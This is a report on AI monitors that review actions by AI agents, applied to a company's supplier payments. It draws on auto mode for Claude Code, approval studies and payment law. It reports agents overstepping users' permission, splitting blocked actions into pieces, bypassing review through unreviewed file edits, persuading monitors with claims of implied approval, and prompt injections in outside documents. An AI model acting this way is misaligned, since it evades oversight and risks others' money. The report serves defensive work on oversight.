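At $50,000 a day, a problem that the furniture maker finds after 20 working days could cost $1 million. Five agents with separate mandates could lose five times as much unless they share a limit. A budget for the whole mandate would help, but it has to be large enough to cover a normal month's bills. On an instant network, the company also can't count on getting any of the money back.

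A cap is a poor safeguard when legitimate payments are large. The furniture maker can't set its limit for timber below $18,400 without blocking an invoice it wants to pay. It can set a lower limit for the stationery shop, and separate limits for each payee are probably worth the trouble. But a household that lets its agent pay the rent still risks losing money it may not be able to spare.

Caps also don't reduce the harm from failing to make a legitimate payment. If timber prices rise and the next invoice comes to $20,300, the rule engine will block the payment, and the supplier may hold back the next delivery until someone raises the limit. The company could refer every such case to a person, but the tighter it sets the limits, the more harmless payments that person will have to approve.

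## The case for a second model as reviewer

The main argument for an AI monitor is that it can read the emails, contracts and order notes that often show whether a payment is right, which a rule on payee, amount and date does not use. For example, a rule engine that blocks the timber supplier's $20,300 invoice cannot find out why the bill went up. The supplier may have sent a letter in August saying that oak would cost 10% more from October. A clerk or a language model could read the letter and release the payment.

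A model also doesn't tire, and it costs far less than paying a person for the 83 hours needed to review 10,000 payments. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports that one fast model's list price was $0.46 per thousand checks of a coding agent's actions, or less than $5 for 10,000. An invoice with its payment history is longer than most of those actions, but even at ten times the price, 10,000 checks would cost less than $50. The model typically answered in about an eighth of a second.

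An AI reviewer does not tire, but it can still be inconsistent. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, the catch rates of two models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Models also differ widely, as the two AI judges in Uchibeke's study did. The case for a second model as reviewer therefore has to be made for a particular model with particular information and instructions.

### How auto mode reviews an action

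Auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent Claude Code, reviews commands and file changes, so its error rates may not apply to payments. Its design is still worth studying step by step, because anyone building a payment monitor faces most of the same choices.

Many actions never reach the monitor. Anthropic's auto mode exempts those that can't change anything, such as reading or searching a file. It also exempts edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Users can exempt other commands by name, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to permit almost anything, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the monitor.

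Everything else goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It works in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If the filter would block the action, the model gets the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully. The second answer decides.

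Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage looks only at what the first has flagged, it can cancel alarms but not add any. It removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. That tradeoff might be worth making. If these rates applied to payments, then in the earlier batch of 10,000 payments, 10 of them bad, the fast filter alone would stop about nine bad payments and some 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight bad payments and 40 harmless ones, so one alarm in six would be real.

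The 17% is a rough figure. It amounts to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore usually means one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. After repeated blocks, auto mode pauses for a person and resumes once that person approves the action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode denies the action if the check returns no verdict. A payment monitor should also block a payment when its check returns no verdict, since a late payment is usually easier to put right than a wrong one.

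Letting an agent retry after a block is riskier with money, because the agent might get a blocked payment through by splitting it into smaller ones. Auto mode's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and a payment monitor could similarly add up recent payments to the same payee.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview on one business plan. The mode became generally available in Claude Code on 10 July. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions on every plan generally start in auto mode unless the user or organisation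 has chosen otherwise.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects accounts from three companies that Anthropic chose to feature. An engineer at Gusto checks every step by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has barred auto mode from approving messages to other people. A payment is more like those cases than like editing a file, since it reaches an outsider and may be impossible to reverse.

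### What the monitor sees

The classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions, which appear as bare commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages and the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read.

The agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier or that a file definitely belonged to the agent. Files and web pages are also a danger because they can contain prompt injections. A separate scanner checks them before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds what looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

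Anthropic also tested giving the classifier more or less information. When it also saw the agent's messages and the outside material, it did worse on the test of overreaching actions. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A monitor apparently needs the user's own words to have good reason to approve an action.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 models as approvers. The models caught 98% of bad requests when they saw details taken from the instruction itself, compared with 30% when they saw the agent's description.

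Withholding so much from the classifier limits what it can check. If the agent cancels a job with a certain number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against prompt injection. It has since filled some gaps by having ordinary software supply facts directly to the classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for example, the software now reports whether there is any such work, and before an upload it reports whether the destination is public.

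### The timber invoice under an AI monitor

Suppose the furniture maker raises its timber cap to $25,000, stops recording an exact amount for each invoice and puts an AI monitor between the agent and the bank. The agent now proposes to pay the invoice for $20,300.

An agent can read the inbox, find a purchase order and draft the payment without review, because none of those steps moves money. Sending the payment does, so it needs review. A company could reasonably exempt a fixed monthly rent paid to the landlord's usual account, but it shouldn't exempt every payment under $500, because a manipulated agent could then send $499 to one stranger after another.

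The fast filter notices that the amount is higher than any earlier payment to this supplier and flags it. For the second look, the monitor should have:

- the purchasing manager's request, in her own words: "Pay this month's supplier invoices when they fall due";
- the mandate, which names the supplier, allows up to $25,000 per payment and expires on 31 December;
- the invoice and the supplier's August letter, as originals rather than summaries;
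- the payee's history from the company's ledger, which shows nine payments of $18,400, all to the same account.

From these, the monitor can tell that the quantity is the same as usual, the price has risen by about as much as the letter announced, the account number hasn't changed and nobody has paid this invoice before. If the manager has said that announced price rises are acceptable, it can allow the payment. If she hasn't, or if the letter is missing, it should refer the payment to a person. If the account number has changed, it should refer the payment however good the explanation, because a person has to phone the supplier.

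The agent may also have attached a note that reads "The manager has agreed to the new price." The monitor shouldn't rely on the note, because if the manager did agree, her message is in the record and the monitor can read it there.

This set-up can't fully copy auto mode. A coding classifier can usually do without the files the agent has read, because a dangerous command tends to look dangerous on its own. But a $20,300 payment order to a regular supplier can look fine and still be wrong, so the monitor has to check it against an invoice and a letter that outsiders wrote. Auto mode withholds this kind of text, which could contain instructions aimed at the monitor.

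Ordinary software could reduce the danger by copying only the amount, quantity and account number into fixed fields. But then the monitor couldn't read the letter about oak prices, and letters like that were the reason for using a model. The company has to decide how much outside writing the monitor should read, given the risk. Whatever it decides, the account number and payment history should come from records that outsiders can't edit.

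### Consent that doesn't cover the payment

When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

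The same mistake can happen with payments, because company records are full of things that look like approval. The purchasing manager may have written "Yes, pay the timber people" about July's invoice and signed a delivery note for the latest boards. A monitor looking for her consent would find both, but neither shows that she agreed to a higher price.

Delegation between agents can also make it look as if a user consented when they didn't. If a purchasing agent tells a payment agent to pay $20,300, that instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so the payment looks fully authorised. Anthropic deals with this by checking a task when one agent hands it to another, while it is still clear that an agent, not the user, chose it.

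Under Anthropic's current rules for the classifier, a general request doesn't clear a block. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval covers only that action unless the user says it is a standing approval. So "pay the timber invoice" would not cover the price rise, but "pay the timber supplier $20,300 at the new price" would.

However, strict rules weaken the case for a model. If the manager must state the amount every time, she is approving payments one by one again, and a rule engine can match an exact amount more reliably than a model. The model is most useful when permission covers more than one payment but still has limits, for example "accept timber price rises of up to 12% this year if the supplier announced them in writing".

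A model can also apply a prohibition that nobody has turned into a rule. Suppose the manager writes, "Don't pay them until they replace the warped boards." In auto mode, a condition like this stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent thinks it has been met. But the classifier looks for such statements in the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that one can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. If the hold has to last for weeks, the company should enter it in the rule engine.

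### Policies with examples and counterexamples

A broad permission needs clear limits, and Beno's study, published in November 2026, measured how much it helps to write them down. He tested mainly decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. The models judged synthetic actions by coding agents against a set of rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. Each rule had only a one-sentence definition in one condition, while the other condition added examples of what the rule did and didn't cover.

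The longer rules raised the catch rate on all 23 models in the main comparison, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the false-alarm rate on 21 of them. With Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for his own product, the catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 30.6% (77 of 252 harmless actions stopped) to 4.8% (12 of 252).

False alarms fell sharply even though Jev's initial false-alarm rate was only 2.5% per rule. There was room for such a drop because 23 rules checked every action, and one false alarm was enough to block the action. A company that keeps adding rules to its payment monitor could likewise end up blocking many legitimate payments, even if each rule rarely raises a false alarm.

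Beno also tested the models on 16 new scenarios, and the catch rate rose for 22 of the 23 models. Three strong models did about as well when he wrote the same boundaries as ordinary paragraphs, so their results seem to depend more on the added information than on the format. When Beno cut off the ends of very long actions, most models missed many more hazards, although he had only 20 such cases. A payment monitor that reads only the first page of a contract could fail in the same way.

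The furniture maker might begin with the rule "Refer any unusual charge from a supplier." A better version would specify that unusual charges include a deposit on an order that normally has none, but exclude delivery charges below $300. Without those details, the model has to guess what the company considers unusual.

These gains may be overstated. AI models wrote and labelled the test cases, and the labels followed the fuller boundaries, so a model with only the short definition could lose marks for a reasonable but narrower reading. The study therefore tests the models' judgement less than their ability to follow stated boundaries, though that is still what a company wants when it writes a payment policy. None of the cases came from real use, and Beno works for Agent Approve, whose policy engine uses these models.

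### Effects of a payment on the books

A clear policy doesn't help if the monitor can't tell what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests Caper, a system that runs each of a coding agent's commands in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. Caper then gives a model a short report of what happened, such as which files changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

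For one of their tests, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command would run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. They varied what the approving model could see:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
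| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predictions reduced harm but left it so uncertain that it still blocked most of the safe twins. Showing it observed effects nearly eliminated those false alarms. Predictions reduced harm slightly more, but the difference was only four tasks out of 102, with a single run of each.

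Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on the same 102 tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. They used another company's model as the classifier, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic supplies it. The tasks with hidden harm were also particularly hard for a reviewer that reads only commands.

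Nobody can send a real payment as a trial and then roll it back, but software can enter the payment in a copy of the company's books and report the result. For the timber invoice, the report might show that the supplier's balance would fall from $20,300 to zero and that the operating account would still cover Friday's wages. If the agent had already paid the invoice, the supplier's balance would drop to minus $20,300. The employee who caught Citi's $81 trillion credit spotted it in the bank's balances, which is some reason to think this information would help. However, the copy would not show who owns the receiving account. Wu and colleagues also tested only coding commands.

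### AI approval of company expenses

Some finance software already lets a model approve spending. Ramp, an American company that provides business cards and expense software, sells an AI reviewer called Policy Agent. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, the agent checks an expense against the customer's written policy, using the receipt, the merchant, the employee's notes and details of the card. It then recommends approval, rejection or review by a person, and tends to recommend review when the policy is ambiguous.

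The customer decides which recommendations take effect automatically. It might let the agent approve expenses below $1,000, or only those from certain merchants or departments. A person can override any decision, and the record includes the agent's reasons, the policy text it cited and the policy version.

The available performance figures all come from Ramp itself. In *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI*, Ramp reports a volume of more than a million expenses a month and says that three in four expenses within policy go through without a person seeing them. In its earlier launch announcement, Ramp claimed that its agents were 99% accurate, caught 15 times more out-of-policy spending than alternatives without AI, and referred 10–15% of expenses to a person. That 10–15% is hard to reconcile with the later article, which implies that a quarter of the expenses within policy still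 reach a manager.

The accuracy figure also means little unless we know what share of expenses break policy. If only 1% do, approving every expense would be 99% accurate.

Ramp analyzed 10,000 expense policies and found that only 66% set a daily limit for meals and only 7% gave an allowable amount for flights. It reports that customers with vague policies have about twice as many expenses sent to a person. Among customers who had used the agent for at least six months, the rate of uncertain decisions fell by about 60% between the first month and the sixth. These figures fit Beno's finding that explicit boundaries reduce needless interruptions, although Ramp's software may also have improved in that time.

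Reviewing expenses is easier than approving supplier payments. With a company card, the employee has usually bought the lunch or the plane ticket before the review begins, so a mistaken approval leaves the company with an expense it might have refused or asked the employee to repay. The decision comes before the company pays only when it is reimbursing an employee.

In unclear cases, Ramp's agent also considers the merchant's history and how reviewers handled similar expenses. That is sensible for a $60 lunch, but doing the same with a supplier invoice could repeat the mistake Anthropic found most often, since approval of last month's payment doesn't show that anyone has agreed to this one.

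## Do automated reviewers catch more than tired people?

Auto mode missed 17% of the overreaching actions in its first published test, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many a person would have missed. When Anthropic published the figure in March 2026, it wrote that the monitor is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. It then measured how carefully people approve actions, and the results appeared in August. Like most of the evidence below, they concern coding commands, not payments.

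### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

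The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and let through only six that a tester had refused. With this many sessions, chance can't explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may make up more of the group that met the dangerous command late. Placing the command at random would largely rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

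Fatigue seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Even if all testers had kept catching dangerous commands at that early rate, auto mode would have caught about five times as many. Giving payment approvers shorter shifts might therefore help less than hoped, if they behave like these testers.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the monitor in this study, so the comparison is incomplete. The 0.4% rate from March is reassuring, but it comes from an earlier version of the monitor and a different set of actions.

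### Single prompts and whole plans

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Neither figure measures how many of the approvals were mistakes.

Many users have also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether. For these users, the monitor adds a check where there was little or none.

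*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Better prompts could help with the second problem, but not when the user has turned prompts off.

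Users treat plans differently from requests to run commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, they reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it once, before the work starts, so they may give it more thought than they give one of many command requests.

Much of the 39% may be ordinary editing by people who wanted a different design, so it isn't a catch rate. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, users decline a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling the agent what to change. The figure is good evidence that users read plans, but weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

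An experiment on approval screens more directly supports the idea that the kind of question matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe agent actions when the screen showed them the relevant evidence. Most of the improvement came from showing the evidence at all. Turning it into a plain statement of the consequence was associated with faster decisions and a further improvement, though the size of that further improvement is very uncertain. The paper also warns that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer, and calls for a study to test this.

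*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports signs of strain in approval of every action, and lists plan review among the alternatives that agent platforms have adopted. For the furniture maker, the equivalent would be approving Friday's payment run as a whole. The screen might read "14 suppliers, $96,000 in total, one new account number", and an approver could make a sensible decision from that line. If the plan instead listed 14 payees with 14 account numbers, the approver would again have to look for one wrong entry among many right ones.

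### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

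Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks because it includes only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose people used each mode equally often and each mode led to 63 seriously harmful sessions, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was identical. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more minor incidents to flag. Anthropic reports the percentages without the session counts, so readers can't check.

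Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work where a mistake does serious damage.

Using a model as the grader could also bias the result in auto mode's favour. When auto mode misses a dangerous action, it has typically detected the danger but misjudged whether the user agreed to it. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will score the action as something the user asked for, and the miss won't be counted. Human approvers presumably make different mistakes, which the grader may be better at detecting. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used would help to settle this.

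None of this means that auto mode is more harmful than manual approval. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the tester study and comes from real projects whose owners had something to lose.

### Attacks by outside testers

Both groups so far mostly dealt with an agent that wasn't trying to cause harm, but Anthropic also commissioned outside tests in which someone was.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The share of attacks that the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

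The prompt-injection test had a more dramatic result but gave less evidence about the monitor. Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without the monitor or other added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about one attempt in 1,100. Because the agents resisted nearly every attack themselves, the monitor had almost nothing to catch.

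The same test shows a larger effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review, which the company has since updated. An automated reviewer can evidently stop many of the attacks that fool an agent, though it may not stop all of them.

The absence of any successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because repeating one scenario ten times isn't like testing ten scenarios. If the 72 scenarios are the independent trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 4% for the true success rate on similar attacks, and new kinds of attack could succeed more often. The developer Willison (2026) accepted that the monitor is better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and asked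 for more independent confirmation of the injection result. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, later succeeded against the monitor in a small number of runs, though he said there were too few to give a general rate. It also reports that Anthropic calls the monitor a best-effort check and not a security guarantee.

### Permissions that leave the limits unclear

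An independent test in April 2026 had given a far worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, scope or level of risk unclear. In one group of tasks, the agent had to cancel certain computing jobs and leave alone similarly named ones that were active or shared.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the ones that went beyond the user's permission (95% confidence interval: about 74% to 87%).

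This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the monitor. They were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the job's state, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used the most convenient tool and wasn't trying to avoid review. A payment agent could bypass review in a similar way if a company reviewed payment orders but let the agent edit the supplier list, since changing an account number there redirects the next payment.

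The monitor did poorly even on the 160 actions it reviewed. It stopped 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had permitted the action. The false-alarm rate is somewhat inflated because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command in pieces and each piece counted again, but correcting for that wouldn't make the results good.

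Ji and colleagues noticed that the monitor often flagged an agent for deleting many things at once, but rarely for deleting a single thing that belonged to someone else. They caution that this pattern partly reflects which tasks they chose. If it holds for payments, a monitor would be much more likely to flag a strange batch of 50 transfers than one ordinary-looking transfer to the wrong supplier. Raising the stakes didn't help much. When the task involved live systems, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, and the monitor still missed about three-quarters of the unauthorised actions.

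Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they built their tasks to be hard in one particular way. They ran each request once and relied on a Claude model to judge the actions, although its judgements agreed well with human labels on a sample of 50. They also didn't give the tasks to human approvers, who might have caught even less if they had clicked through the same ambiguous requests, or nearly everything if they had been careful and asked "which jobs do you mean?"

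The test used the April version of auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the monitor's default model. The company has also given the monitor more information about the user's files and, in September, stopped it from automatically approving several more kinds of action. These changes may well have improved the rates on the actions it reviews. According to Wu and colleagues, edits inside the project folder were still exempt from review in October.

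### An AI manager in charge of discounts

There is much less evidence about decisions involving money. The closest comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly by giving discounts to nearly anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

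The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but authorised about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. Anthropic thought the shop may have started to make money despite the manager's decisions.

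Some of the leniency had moved from discounts to a category nobody had set out to control, much as the coding agent's changes moved to files nobody reviewed. Someone who looked only at discounts would have called this reviewer a success. A company testing a payment monitor should therefore count everything that leaves the account, including refunds and credits, not just the kind of payment it bought the monitor to check.

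Claudius and its manager also ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The manager's review added nothing in this case because the manager judged the contract as favorably as Claudius had.

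Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to procedures than to the manager. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. These checks took longer and led to higher prices, but the offers were realistic.

Seymour Cash was not a typical AI monitor. It had sales targets, and it spent whole nights chatting with the agent it was supposed to supervise, whereas auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's messages. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to outwit the shop. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, which are now old. Nobody judged whether each request deserved approval, so the manager's catch rate can't be worked out from the 89%, just as human approvers' catch rate can't be worked out from the 97%.

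### From coding commands to payments

How much of this applies to payments depends on which half of the comparison one has in mind. Auto mode's own results vary enormously with the cases:

| Actions in the test | Bad actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions (March 2026) | 83% of 52 | 0.4%, on a separate set of 10,000 |
| Clearly dangerous commands (August 2026) | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
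| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 93% | Not reported |
| Actions with unclear permission (April 2026), reviewed actions only | 29.7% | 31.9% |

The monitor versions also differ, but that can hardly explain a spread this wide. A monitor does well when the action itself is visibly dangerous, but badly when the danger depends on what the user meant to permit. Bad payments are often of the second kind. An order to pay $18,400 to a stranger's account looks exactly like an order to pay the timber supplier, except for the account number. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to how many bad payments a monitor would catch, and the true figure could easily be much lower.

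The finding about human reviewers probably transfers to payments better than the finding about automated ones, because a finance clerk approving a stream of harmless requests has the same reasons to stop reading as the testers did. Still, the testers had unusually little reason to be careful. They had no money at stake, the code wasn't theirs, and nobody would ask them next month why they had approved a command. A clerk who could lose her job over a $400,000 transfer will presumably look harder at it, and she can also phone the supplier. But a changed digit in an account number is much easier to overlook than the clearly dangerous commands the testers saw. The available evidence doesn't show whether, overall, clerks would catch more bad requests than the testers did or fewer.

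Payment approvers could plausibly catch 40% of bad payments while a monitor catches 30%, as auto mode did on the ambiguous tasks. The person would then be the better reviewer, even though Anthropic's study found a 75-point gap in favor of the automated reviewer.

Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason for caution. It sells both the agent and the monitor, and it benefits when customers let the agent run for hours without interruption. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes invented results unlikely. But a company can favour its own product without inventing results, for example by testing it on the types of command that its rules already name or by choosing which comparisons to publish. Anthropic has, however, been fairly open about the monitor's limits.

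### A trial with real payment approvers

A payment trial could settle most of this without any new technology. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing human oversight by slipping known-bad items into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. For items taken from past records, it suggests having someone with enough time and resources first work out the right answer. The difference between that answer and busy reviewers' decisions measures what the process misses.

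A payments version of the trial would run in companies' own finance departments. Staff would approve payments on their usual screens, knowing that test payments would appear in the next few months but not when. The software would hold every test payment after approval, without alerting staff, so that no money moved. Employers would have to promise not to punish anyone for missing a test payment, because otherwise staff would have a reason to hunt for tests and neglect their ordinary work.

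The test payments should cover the different sources of bad payments: a forged change of bank details, a duplicate under a new invoice number, an order nobody wanted, and an invoice with hidden instructions to the agent. Each should be paired with a legitimate payment that looks the same on the payment order. For the forged change of bank details, this would be a payment to a supplier that really had changed banks.

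Wu and colleagues' tests on coding commands show why the safe twins matter. One safety model blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and also 8.8% of the safe ones that looked identical, so it showed no ability to tell them apart. If the trial had included only dangerous commands, the model would have appeared to have a small but real ability to detect danger.

Every reviewer would judge the same payments. A rule engine and an AI monitor could record their decisions without affecting the payments, while the staff's decisions took effect as usual. The trial should also vary the staff's conditions at random. Some would review 20 payments in a sitting and others 200, with the test payment early or late, to separate the effect of fatigue from that of careless people working faster. Some would see the usual screen, and others one that highlighted changes since the last payment. Reviewers should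 be free to phone suppliers, and the organisers would need to arrange for someone to answer truthfully about the test cases.

The experiment would be difficult to run because it needs so many payments. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 97 bad payments per group. If one payment in 1,000 is a test, each group needs about 97,000 payments, and more if a handful of people approve most of them. The organisers could make tests more common, but approvers would then come to expect them and pay closer attention than they do in ordinary work. This problem was extreme in the study of approval screens, where half the requests were malicious. A rate of one in 200 might be a reasonable compromise. It would require about 19,400 payments per group, which several mid-sized companies could supply together.

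Someone with no stake in the outcome should write the test payments and keep them secret from the companies that sell the monitors. The results should include the number of bad payments missed, the money lost, false alarms, staff hours and bills paid late. It would also help to have a few skilled people design payments to get past each reviewer, because real fraudsters will do the same once they know what kind of reviewer they face.

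## What payment law asks for, and who bears the loss

A company that wants to replace its human payment approvers with an AI monitor needs to know whether the law allows it and who pays for the bad payments the monitor misses. In the United States, none of the main payment rules requires a person to approve each payment. Liability there depends on whether the account holder gave someone the means to pay and whether the bank followed the checks it had agreed to. European law comes much closer to requiring a person, because the payer must by default authenticate each electronic payment, but there are several exemptions, including one for payments that an automated risk score rates as safe.

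### Bank transfers and card payments by American consumers

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It already recognises advance permission, since a consumer can authorise a transfer once and have it recur at regular intervals without further action. Its protection against loss depends on whether a transfer was unauthorised. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

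The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card, a code or other means of getting into the account. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when a relative or colleague goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss from such transfers unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make transfers.

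An AI agent fits this rule awkwardly, because the rule defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Goodwin nonetheless considers the question largely settled, and says users are responsible for what follows when they give their credentials to a third party, human or AI. That is probably right, because the consumer is responsible on either reading of the rule. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, the consumer gave that company access. If the agent is just the consumer's own software, she started the transfer herself.

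Switching the agent off in its own settings may not protect her, because the exception depends on her notifying the bank. Someone who has lost confidence in an agent should tell the bank as well.

A manipulated agent is a harder case. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. But a fraudster who hides instructions in an email never obtains the password. The agent still has it and makes the transfer. The consumer could argue that the fraudster started the payment, using the agent as a tool. The definitions don't settle that argument, and a bank would surely resist it.

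Regulation Z governs credit cards. According to Goodwin, a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for her, so it arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute charges for goods she did not accept or receive, and in practice the merchant bears that loss. Goodwin expects that some consumers who regret the agent's choice will dispute the purchase as a failed delivery. Merchants with too many disputes risk penalties or the loss of their card processing.

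### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents

The card networks have added requirements of their own. Goodwin describes the new rules and guidance from Visa and Mastercard as an attempt to slow adoption, make users define exactly what they delegate, and keep the transactions secure. Its specific examples come from Visa, which requires a company that lets users pay through agents to:

- register with the network;
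- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce controls that match what the user delegated;
- keep records of the authorisation and the details of each transaction.

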